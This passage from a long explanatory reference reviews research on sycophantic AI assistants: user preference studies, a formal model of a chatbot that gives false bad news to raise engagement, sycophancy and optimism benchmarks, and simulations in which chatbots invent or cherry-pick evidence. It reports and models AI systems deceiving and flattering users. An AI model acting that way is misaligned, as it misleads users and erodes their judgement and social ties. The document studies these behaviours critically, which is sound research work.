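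In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often described it as objective.

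A longer experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned an assistant had 12 conversations each, about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the affirming assistant felt more understood than those with the neutral one, were in a better mood after talking, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also came closer to preferring the assistant to friends and family for advice. This shift was statistically associated with feeling understood, mood and finding the conversations helpful, but not with greater certainty. The affirming group was no more certain of its views than the neutral group.

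Nobody asked participants how well they expected things to turn out, so the experiments don't measure anticipatory utility. Hope might explain part of the improvement in mood. But the reasons participants gave were about how the assistant treated them, and many of the conversations were about whether the participant had behaved reasonably towards somebody else. These are retrospective preferences, which the news model leaves out. The experiments don't measure return visits either, because the researchers paid participants to complete all 12 conversations, and participants chose between versions after three exchanges with each.

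These results seem to conflict with those of Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants enjoyed a more sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one. The difference may come from the tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann paid people for good decisions, which gave them a reason to dislike empty agreement, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about private troubles, where sympathy is part of what people want. The baselines also differed, because Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from the neutral assistant's answers in a separate step. That assistant was probably less warm than an ordinary chatbot, which already affirms people a good deal. The founder's question resembles both tasks, since she has money at stake but won't learn soon whether the advice was good.

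Three weeks with the affirming assistant also left people slightly less satisfied with real-world social contact. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the affirming assistant led people to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, and to feel that they had already talked the problem through enough. An assistant could thus bring users back by making the alternatives look worse, without raising anyone's hopes. For example, a founder who has already received sympathy from ChatGPT may not ask a friend who once ran a start-up for advice.

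### A chatbot that gains from bad news

If people engage more when they need support, a provider may do better by lowering their spirits. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026), an August paper on emotional-support chatbots, models this case. It contains no data, but its model is a useful alternative to Eliaz and Spiegler's because it is based on a different idea of what engagement is.

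A user is either in a bad emotional state, and needs support, or in a good one. The chatbot can detect which, but she knows only that the chance of the bad state is p. The chatbot tells her how she is doing, and she then decides whether to engage, that is, to continue the conversation. Her payoff is 1 − x if she engages when she needs support, x if she stays away when she doesn't, and zero otherwise, so she engages whenever she thinks the chance that she needs support is at least x. The chatbot's objective is to have her engage in either state.

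Suppose that p is 0.3 and x is 0.5. Without any message, the user thinks that she is probably fine and stays away. The chatbot's best policy is to tell everyone who needs support the truth, and to give false bad news to a share of the others equal to

[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − x)/x] = (0.3/0.7) × (0.5/0.5) ≈ 43%

Suppose 300 of 1,000 users need support. The chatbot tells all 300 that they are doing badly, and tells 300 of the other 700 the same. A user who hears this knows how often the chatbot exaggerates, so she puts her chance of needing support at one half, which is just enough to keep her talking. Engagement is therefore 60%, twice the share of users who need support.

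Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception leaves users no worse off, since their average payoff is 0.35 with or without it. The payoffs in the table were calculated for this reference from the paper's assumptions to check this conclusion.

| Chatbot | False bad news to users who are fine | Engagement | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | None | 0% | 0.35 |
| Honest | None | 30% | 0.50 |
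| Seeking engagement | 43% | 60% | 0.35 |

The claim holds when the engagement-seeking chatbot is compared with a silent one, but not when it is compared with an honest one. Pahuja and colleagues treat the two alike because they assume that a user who always hears the truth never engages. But a user who reliably learns that she needs support has good reason to engage. With an honest chatbot, the 300 users who need support would get it and the 700 who don't would do other things, for an average of 0.50. In general, honest information is worth p(1 − x) to users, here 0.15, and they lose all of that value with the engagement-seeking chatbot.

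Pahuja and colleagues extend the model to users who have some sense of their own state. They correctly find that the chatbot must then lie less, but they are wrong that users' payoff stays the same. If the user's own impression is right 60% of the time, the chatbot can give false bad news to only about 29% of those who are fine. By this reference's calculation, engagement falls to 50% and the user's payoff rises to 0.40, so knowing how they feel protects users more than the paper finds.

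The chatbot uses the same method as the prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion*. The user's expectations are right on average, so the policy that lowers her payoff by 0.15 lowers the payoff she expects by the same amount. A provider that wanted these users to be hopeful, and told them the truth about what causes what, would do best to answer honestly. A provider therefore gains from honesty if it measures how much people like an answer, and from making users pessimistic if it measures how often they continue.

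There is little evidence that tuning on engagement makes assistants gloomy. Meta's characters became more cheerful as their engagement grew, though a cheerful character could still tell people that they need to talk. The April 2025 version of ChatGPT tried to keep conversations going and sometimes reinforced negative emotions, which fits *Sweet Little Lies* better than it fits the news model, but it also lavished praise on people.

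If the provider rewarded further messages, the founder's assistant might find one more serious gap in her business plan each evening and offer to go through it with her. It would be more likely to call the plan excellent if the provider rewarded thumbs-up. A cleaner experiment than any these companies have reported would be to tune two copies of the same assistant, one on thumbs-up and the other on further messages, and see whether they err in opposite directions about how well the user is doing.

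## Do assistants give false accounts of users' control, and optimistic answers with them?

Researchers know a good deal about how often assistants side with users, but much less about what assistants tell users about the causes of success. Some evidence suggests that language models' forecasts lean towards good outcomes. The news model predicts that false stories about control and optimistic news will appear in the same answers, but no study cited here looks for the two together.

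### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the fullest measurement, published in *Science* in March as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They sent 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three kinds of message: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. A language model then classified each answer by whether it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

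Forum readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average. The models endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more often. Cheng and colleagues' headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

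These differences are probably in percentage points, because the chart for the advice requests labels each model's bar with its distance from the 39%, and a ratio can't be calculated for the forum posts, where people's rate was zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests. That rate leaves out most answers, which took no clear side. The median model took a side in only 885 cases.

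Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a quarrel from their own lives. The table gives the effect of endorsement in each experiment, on seven-point scales.

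| Effect of endorsement on | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801) | Real quarrel (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgement of themselves were smaller in real quarrels than in imagined ones, but still clear. Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

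This is good evidence that people prefer approval to criticism and say they would come back for it, but not that they want more approval than ordinary assistants already give. The experiments had no neutral version, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The endorsing chatbot in the third experiment endorsed people about as often as leading products do. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked a chatbot less when it was more sycophantic than usual, so users may be content with roughly as much approval as they get now.

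### Being right is different from being in control

If an assistant tells the founder that she was right to resign, it is judging a past decision, and as noted earlier, this doesn't raise the payoff she expects. Telling her that the app's success is up to her is a claim about what causes that success.

Endorsement may even be closer to an excuse than to an empowering story. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and readers became less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. An empowering story about a quarrel would be that the friendship will recover if the user apologises, which should make her keener to do so. Nobody asked participants whether an apology would work, so they may have thought it unnecessary rather than useless. Still, an answer that leaves people less inclined to act is a poor example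 of a story in which everything depends on their actions.

Assistants do seem to exaggerate users' control in some relationship advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 online posts with the most popular human reply to each. When the human reply recommended leaving a partner, the models tended to recommend communicating and working through the problem. One woman wrote that her partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top human reply called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behaviour made her feel.

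That question implies that his behaviour depends on how she talks to him. The question could equally come from a general reluctance to tell strangers to end their relationships, and the popular reply isn't necessarily right. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to ask the models how likely such a conversation is to work and compare their answers with what happens to couples like this one.

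### What sycophancy tests measure

Existing tests of sycophancy were not built to detect causal claims, and they disagree even on what they were built for. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts them by what the assistant was sycophantic about and whether it was openly sycophantic. Many papers fall into more than one group.

| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | Abilities and character | Feelings |
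|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as open agreement or praise | 44 papers | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit, such as framing or omission | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The empowering narrative has no fixed place in this table. If the founder says that hard work will be enough and the assistant doesn't correct her, the answer belongs with the 11 papers on uncorrected flawed premises. But if she asks only whether to launch and the assistant volunteers that hard work will be enough, most of these tests wouldn't flag the answer, because it neither agrees with anything she has said nor praises her.

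Ye and colleagues point out that two well-known sycophancy tests put Gemini models at opposite ends of their rankings. SycEval, which checks whether a model abandons its answer when the user disputes it, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic. ELEPHANT, which scores advice for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, ranked it the least. Both rankings could be right, because they measure different behaviours. If a company reports a better score on one test, we learn little about the behaviour the other measures, and nothing about whether the company's assistant misstates what success depends on.

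Experts also disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. About 94% of the researchers considered sycophancy a significant problem, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. None of the 24 behaviours was a claim about the causes of success. A California bill, SB 1119, defines excessive sycophancy by its likely effect on a user's autonomy and decisions. A false story about control might meet that definition even though the usual tests would not detect it.

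There is also a risk of counting good manners as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue that common measures penalise receptive conversation, where a speaker shows she understands the other person's view while disagreeing with it. They took human replies telling forum users they were in the wrong and had a language model make the replies more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but sycophancy scores rose sharply on the measures from ELEPHANT and an earlier test of positivity.

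In an experiment with 200 people, the rewritten human replies scored 1.5 points higher for quality than the originals on a seven-point scale, and participants thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the rewritten versions. The result held among participants who thought that person was in the wrong. Rewriting the models' own replies added only 0.13 points, probably because those were already fairly receptive.

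A better test would separate the verdict from its wording. Isley and colleagues do this by presenting each quarrel twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral account of other people. They count how often the neutral version draws more blame, with ties counting as half, so a score of 0.5 means no overall bias toward the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. On this measure, the newest models don't favor the user.

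The criticism weakens the *Science* study only slightly, because the study classified whether an answer endorsed the user's action, and a kind tone alone shouldn't have raised its rates much. But a model that endorses the user's action might endorse the same action by a stranger, which would make it lenient rather than deferential. The forum's verdict is also open to dispute. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, participants took the writer's side 27% of the time even when the top human comment and a model both blamed the writer. Cheng and colleagues report, however, that their results held up when they used judgements from paid online workers instead of the forum's.

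The assistant's answer to the founder's question has to be checked against the record of what happened to people who launched. Comparing it with the answer to a stranger's version of the story would not be enough, because an assistant that tells everybody that success depends only on effort would give both the same answer and pass.

### What assistants attribute success to

Very little evidence exists on the causal stories that assistants tell, and most of it comes from neighbouring questions. The closest study is *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), which set out to find demographic bias. It gave three open models short accounts of a named person succeeding or failing, in areas such as education, healthcare, the workplace and economics. The model then chose among four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, or luck. Raj and colleagues scored each group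 of answers as

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that explanation. A positive score means that it favours causes within the person.

The models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to difficulty or luck. Model size also seemed to matter. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort and least on difficulty, while the much smaller Aya-Expanse-8B relied mainly on difficulty and luck to explain both success and failure.

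The larger models' preference for effort does not establish that they give the empowering narrative, because the score treats effort and ability alike. A model that gave 60% to effort and 10% to ability would score the same as one that gave 10% to effort and 60% to ability, but only the first model's answers would imply that people control their results. The contrast between success and failure also doesn't fit the empowering narrative, which holds the person responsible for both. Crediting people for their successes and blaming circumstances for their failures is ordinary flattery. The models were also explaining finished events in a stranger's life, from a fixed list of answers, with no correct answer to compare them with.

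Models don't seem to exaggerate personal responsibility in health more than people do. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models and people read a story about a person's behaviour and illness and rated the person's responsibility for each on a five-point scale. Models and people gave almost the same ratings for the behaviour (4.43 and 4.42), and models gave slightly lower ratings for the disease (3.76 against 3.94). However, responsibility is partly a moral idea, and the study compared models with public opinion rather than medical data, so both models and people could be wrong about how much behaviour affects the disease.

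Some tests whose names sound relevant measure something else. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for "self-serving bias" by telling a model that it has passed or failed a task and asking how far factors internal to the model explain the result, so it measures what models say about themselves rather than about users. None of these studies checks assistants' advice to users about careers, health, money or education against experts or records, so the first half of the prediction is essentially untested.

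### Whether the forecasts are too rosy

There is more evidence on optimism, and some of it comes from tasks with no user to please. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models look up prices and news for large American companies as of a given date, then forecast each share's return. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 predicted a rise in 69% to 70% of 396 cases, while prices rose in 51%.

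GPT-5.6 predicted the direction of the price correctly 78.2% of the time. By this reference's calculation from the published figures, it forecast a rise in about 96% of the cases where the price rose and in about 41% of those where it fell. The figures are about 97% and 40% for one of the other two models, and nearly 100% and 38% for the other. These estimates assume that the models never forecast a return of exactly zero. The optimistic bias in the news model follows the same pattern. The resemblance to the 41% in the American dream example is a coincidence, since nobody had set these forecasts to maximise hope.

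A forecaster without any optimism could produce some of this pattern. Shares rise slightly more often than they fall, so when the evidence is weak, a rise is usually the best guess. Guo and colleagues also kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time supported what happened next, so the rates may differ in ordinary cases. The models predicted movements that were too small, typically only about 40% as large as the actual ones.

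Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report that 14 of 16 models are optimistic and that only Anthropic's two larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are pessimistic. I don't think their measure supports this. They asked each model for the chance of success, S, in 60 everyday scenarios, and separately for the chance of failure, F. Their score is

S − (100 − F)

which is the same as S + F − 100. It rises when a model overstates the chance of success, but it rises just as much when the model overstates the chance of failure. A model that gave a hopeless venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero.

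The score reflects a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question mentions. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models rated as optimistic, gave an average of about 57% when asked about success and 56% when asked about failure. Averaged across the two ways of asking, its estimate of success is 51%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by this reference's calculation. The gap between them shrinks from 21 points on the published score to under 4, and because the scenarios are invented, nobody knows which model is closer to the truth.

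The habit could still make answers more optimistic in practice. A founder who asks how likely she is to succeed would be told 57%, while one who asks how likely she is to fail would be told 56%, which implies a 44% chance of success. If hopeful people ask the first question more often, they will get more hopeful answers. This is agreement with the question rather than with the person. In the two models that Cho and Koshiyama checked, the score moved by less than two points when the scenario concerned "you" or "your friend" instead of "a person". The habit disappeared when the scenario stated the true success rate, because the models repeated that rate.

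Models may also rate ideas too highly. In *GUIDE* (2025), general-purpose models such as GPT-4o-mini gave research ideas higher ratings than human reviewers did. Their ratings also varied much less, so weak ideas probably gained the most. These were small models by today's standards, though. An unbiased rating is harder to define for business ideas. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas and found that the experts persistently disagreed. An assistant's rating of the dog-walking app could be above one expert's score and below another's. The outcomes of similar apps would be a better standard.

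The most detailed evidence concerns investment advice, though it measures risk more than optimism. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini 270 times how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. The recommended portfolios were less diversified and more expensive than a fund that tracks the world's stock markets. More than 93% of the money in shares went to American companies, against 59% in the fund. The three largest holdings, where they were among the most heavily traded assets of the previous three months, made up as much as 28% of a portfolio, against 9% in the fund. Portfolios from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer models at the time, carried similar risks.

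More than half of the money also went into single shares and actively managed investments. This bears on the empowering narrative because one of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples is an amateur who believes that active management will make his portfolio rise. But the researchers recorded only the chatbots' recommendations, not any promised returns or claims that picking shares would beat the market. About 95% of the answers included a disclaimer. Familiar company names in the training text would explain the concentration at least as well as a tendency to please users.

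The portfolios also varied with the investor's stated attitude to risk. Cautious investors had as little as 0.67% of their money in heavily traded favourites, while those willing to take a lot of risk had up to 38%. A good human adviser would make some adjustment like this, so the adjustment alone isn't evidence of optimism. To separate optimism from agreement, a study has to keep the facts the same and vary the user's mood, because an assistant that was only being agreeable would give gloomy answers to a worried user.

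### Testing the story and the news together

It is still unknown whether users reward assistants for combining a false story with an optimistic answer, and whether assistants do so. An experiment on users could settle the first question. Participants would play the founder for real money, paying $1 to launch and competing for a $10 prize. Strong and weak markets would be equally common, and coming first would win the prize only in a strong market. Of those who launch, 20% would come first in strong markets and all would in weak ones.

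Each participant would get one of four assistants, which would tell either the true or the empowering story and report the market either accurately or with half of the weak markets described as strong. The researchers would tell participants how often the assistant exaggerates, because the news model assumes that people know. It then predicts these average expected earnings, calculated here from its formulas:

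- 50 cents with the true story and accurate news
- 50 cents with the false story and accurate news
- 25 cents with the true story and rosy news
- $1.58 with the false story and rosy news, though participants would actually earn 25 cents

The numbers need to be this lopsided because the noise in people's answers could easily hide a small effect. In the earlier two-by-two example, the combination raised expectations by only 2% of the prize.

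The success rate that the assistant quotes would also have to come from earlier participants who received the same kind of news. That rate would be 20% of launches if the news was accurate and 47% if it was rosy. If the assistant instead quoted the 60% rate from people who had launched in every market, the false story alone would raise expectations to $2.50. That would be a fair test of the case with many small competing outlets, but it would no longer test the claim that neither half works alone.

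Before learning any results, participants would state how much they expect to earn, with a bonus for accuracy, and rate the answer. A day later they would choose an assistant for another round. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment already includes much of this design. After each decision, its participants rated how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was and made a choice with real consequences about using it again. That experiment varied how sycophantic the chatbot was, while the new one would need to vary the chatbot's causal story.

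The four assistants should sound equally warm, or the ratings may reflect tone. Isley and colleagues found that telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive moved its verdicts towards the user, from 0.47 to 0.56 on their scale. When the model settled its verdict before rewording the answer, the score was only 0.48. The same procedure would work here if the story and the market report were fixed before anyone adjusted the wording.

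The false story and the optimistic answer together have to give people more hope than the honest answer does. A false story that helps more when the answer is optimistic would not be enough, because honesty could still give people the most hope. If expected earnings rose but ratings and return visits did not, hope would not explain what users reward. If optimistic answers raised hopes even with a true story, users would not be discounting those answers as the model assumes.

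Reversing the odds would be another check. If everybody who launched in a strong market came first, and only 20% of those who launched in a weak one did, the combination should lower expected earnings from $4.50 to $2.92. An assistant that was merely encouraging would probably please people in both versions.

To answer the second question, researchers would audit real assistants using markets where the results of past launches are known. For each market, they would ask the assistant how strong demand is, and how likely the founder is to come first if she launches in a strong market, if she launches in a weak one, and if she doesn't launch. An assistant that tells the empowering story will give the same chance for both kinds of market and a lower one for not launching. Its answers about demand will show whether it describes weak markets as strong. Users rarely ask for such figures, so the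 audit should also look for the same claims in ordinary advice to founders who sound hopeful, worried and neutral.

The researchers could then count how often both errors occur in one answer. If 30% of answers contained the false story and 40% contained rosy news, both would appear together in 12% of answers by chance. The news model predicts a higher share, which would grow as a company tunes more on engagement. A generally cheerful assistant would also make both errors in more than 12% of answers, so the researchers would need to include the earlier questions about knees and washing machines, where the news model predicts no false story about control.

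## Do users discount biased answers, as the model assumes?

The people in Eliaz and Spiegler's model know how often their source reports bad conditions as good, and they discount its reports accordingly. Optimistic reports therefore raise their hopes only when combined with a false story, whereas people who believe what they read would become more hopeful even without one.

Suppose the founder is one of these people, and the assistant reports strong demand every time. As before, launching costs 0.25, and launchers come first half the time in strong markets and always in weak ones. If the assistant tells her the true story, she looks at the success rate in strong markets and expects 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If it tells her the empowering story, she looks at the success rate among all launchers, which is 75% because half of them were in weak markets, and expects 0.50. Either way, founders receive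 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0 on average. (These figures, and the others up to the next heading, are this reference's own calculation.)

| When the assistant always reports strong demand | Expected with the true story | Expected with the empowering story | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder discounts fully | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Founder takes the news at face value | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

An honest assistant would have led a trusting founder to expect 0.125. Optimistic answers alone double that expectation, and the false story doubles it again. A provider that wanted hopeful users would still choose both, but optimistic answers would raise hopes even without the story. The model's strict pairing of the two therefore depends on users discounting biased answers.

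This can happen even when users don't fully trust the assistant. Suppose the founder thinks the assistant reports a share x of weak markets as strong, when it actually reports all of them as strong. After a good report she puts the chance of strong demand at 1/(1 + x), so with the true story she expects 0.5/(1 + x) − 0.25. That is more than 0.125 whenever x is below one third. She can know that the assistant exaggerates and still be too hopeful, because she underestimates how much it does.

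If users trust what they are told, a provider also gains from optimism in cases where honesty is best under the model's assumptions. In the earlier reversed example, where launchers always come first in strong markets and half the time in weak ones, honest reports lead the founder to expect 0.375. If she believed constant good news, she would expect 0.75 with the true story and 0.50 with the empowering one. The provider's best policy would then be to exaggerate how good conditions are but tell the truth about what causes success. An assistant tuned on hope might therefore understate how serious a knee injury is, but it probably wouldn't overstate what exercise can do.

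### Conversations with a chatbot that agrees

The damage a biased source can do to a careful reasoner depends heavily on whether she knows about the bias. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated long conversations between a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' rule. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at even odds. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time, and reports one. When its reply is impartial, it picks at random, and when its reply is sycophantic, it supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary.

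The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. They began with naive users, who assume that the chatbot is impartial. Almost none of these users became that confident when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. The rate rose significantly even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

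The table gives the rates in between, calculated for this reference from the paper's settings. Each reply multiplies or divides a naive user's odds by 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it. Each rate is the share of naive users who would ever reach that confidence. Some of the rates would be slightly lower with a limit of 100 rounds.

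| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot may only select true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

For comparison, Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval for a rough estimate that 50% to 70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic. The right-hand column covers a chatbot that never states a falsehood, like an assistant that cites real sources but chooses the ones its user will like. Forcing the chatbot to be accurate greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

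Chandra and colleagues then simulated informed users, who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how sycophantic it is as they talk to it. Far fewer of them became deluded. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, their rate of delusion was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot, but it fell at higher levels because constant agreement is easy to spot. Informed users did worse with a chatbot that only selected which true facts to present than with one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

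The paper's title overstates the danger to informed users. When a person who understands how her evidence reaches her is 99% sure of something, she is wrong about one time in a hundred. So an informed user's chance of a delusional spiral can't exceed about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible (also this reference's calculation). The alarming rates are for users who reason perfectly from a wrong belief about their source. Eliaz and Spiegler's audience is even better informed than the paper's informed users, because it knows the exact rate of exaggeration from the start.

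These simulated chatbots repeat whatever the user says, so some naive users become certain of the truth for no good reason and others become certain of the falsehood. The chatbots don't favor hopeful beliefs, so a founder who began with a passing doubt could end up convinced that nobody wants her app.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Real people seem to behave more like the naive users when they aren't told how a chatbot chooses its evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as biased sampling. A user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with the kind of example she would see if the hypothesis were true. She treats the example as a fair sample of the world and becomes more confident, although it reflects only what she said.

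Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples don't change the average belief of a large group, but do make individuals surer of whatever they guessed at the start. The proof assumes that people state a hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so a founder who is 60% sure that effort decides everything would say so 60% of the time. A real founder would probably say so every time, and then the chatbot's examples would also raise the group's average belief that effort decides everything.

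Their experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A typical wrong guess is narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied new sequences for the second and third rounds, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

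| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and they lost confidence because the numbers kept breaking the narrower rules they had guessed. The confidence comparison is less reliable because 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots in how often participants found the rule could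 be due to chance.

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone doesn't appear to have held people back, and the choice of examples mattered more.

A false story about control could plausibly take hold this way without anyone tuning an assistant to tell it. If the founder says she thinks success comes down to persistence, the assistant might answer with three real founders who persisted and succeeded. To correct for the selection, she would have to ask which founders the assistant would have named if she had said success comes down to timing.

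### Sycophantic advice that narrowed differences

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment points the other way. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten of 30 decisions that economists commonly study, such as dividing money with a stranger, splitting savings between a safe account and a share fund, forecasting a company's earnings and working out a tax bill. Most of the decisions carried real payments. Participants read the problem, said which way they were leaning, and then decided either straight away or after about three minutes with a chatbot.

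The ordinary chatbot, which imitated ChatGPT's usual manner, was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet compared with having no chat, talking to it lowered the decisions of people leaning towards a higher number by 0.11 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning towards a lower number by 0.10. Without a chat, the two groups' decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap.

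The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though often by too little to rule out chance. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a widening close to statistical significance. Results for moral questions and for questions without a correct answer were no different from the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

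Instructing the assistant to make participants feel confident in their leaning raised the share of arguments supporting that leaning to 77%. The narrowing then almost disappeared (0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero). So sycophancy pushes people apart, but at ordinary levels another effect outweighs it.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users can still learn from a chatbot that favors their views. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. A person leaning one way has probably overlooked reasons to go the other way, so she may learn more from the 38% of arguments that oppose her view than from the 62% that support it. They also suggest that people may know how to discount flattery, much as shoppers discount advertising.

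The evidence that users discount biased answers is mixed. People who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than less frequent users did, as they would if experience had taught them to discount. But participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI responded no differently from other participants. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect, but this doesn't show whether users discounted its answers, because even users who discounted perfectly would learn less from a source that left out more of the opposing case.

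Participants' certainty is better evidence of whether they discounted the bias. The more sycophantic chatbot made them surer of their decisions than the ordinary one did, although it seemed to improve their accuracy less. If they had fully discounted its bias, its poorer advice would have left them less sure than the ordinary chatbot's did. Batista and Griffiths found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy in their puzzle.

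### Whether the market pushes towards more flattery

If users fail to discount biased answers, competition might favor the assistants that mislead them most. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs of this by sending 54 other models the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task. Every model gave more arguments for the leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the enhanced version. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the rise could be due to chance. At that pace, models would take about ten years to reach the enhanced version's level.

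Participants liked the chatbot with enhanced sycophancy slightly less, rating it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. On average, 65% of participants chose to use the same chatbot again after a conversation, and the extra sycophancy lowered that share by only 1.5 percentage points. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised it by 5.6 points, so a company would gain far more by improving its model than by adjusting how much it agrees.

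A company might still lose users by making its assistant less agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss subjects such as the four-day week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, each set up with different instructions. The ordinary version, which had no special instructions, already agreed with users' stated views about 72% of the time on one standard test. Two versions that were more sycophantic earned no better ratings than the ordinary one. But a version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and people also found it less respectful and less trustworthy.

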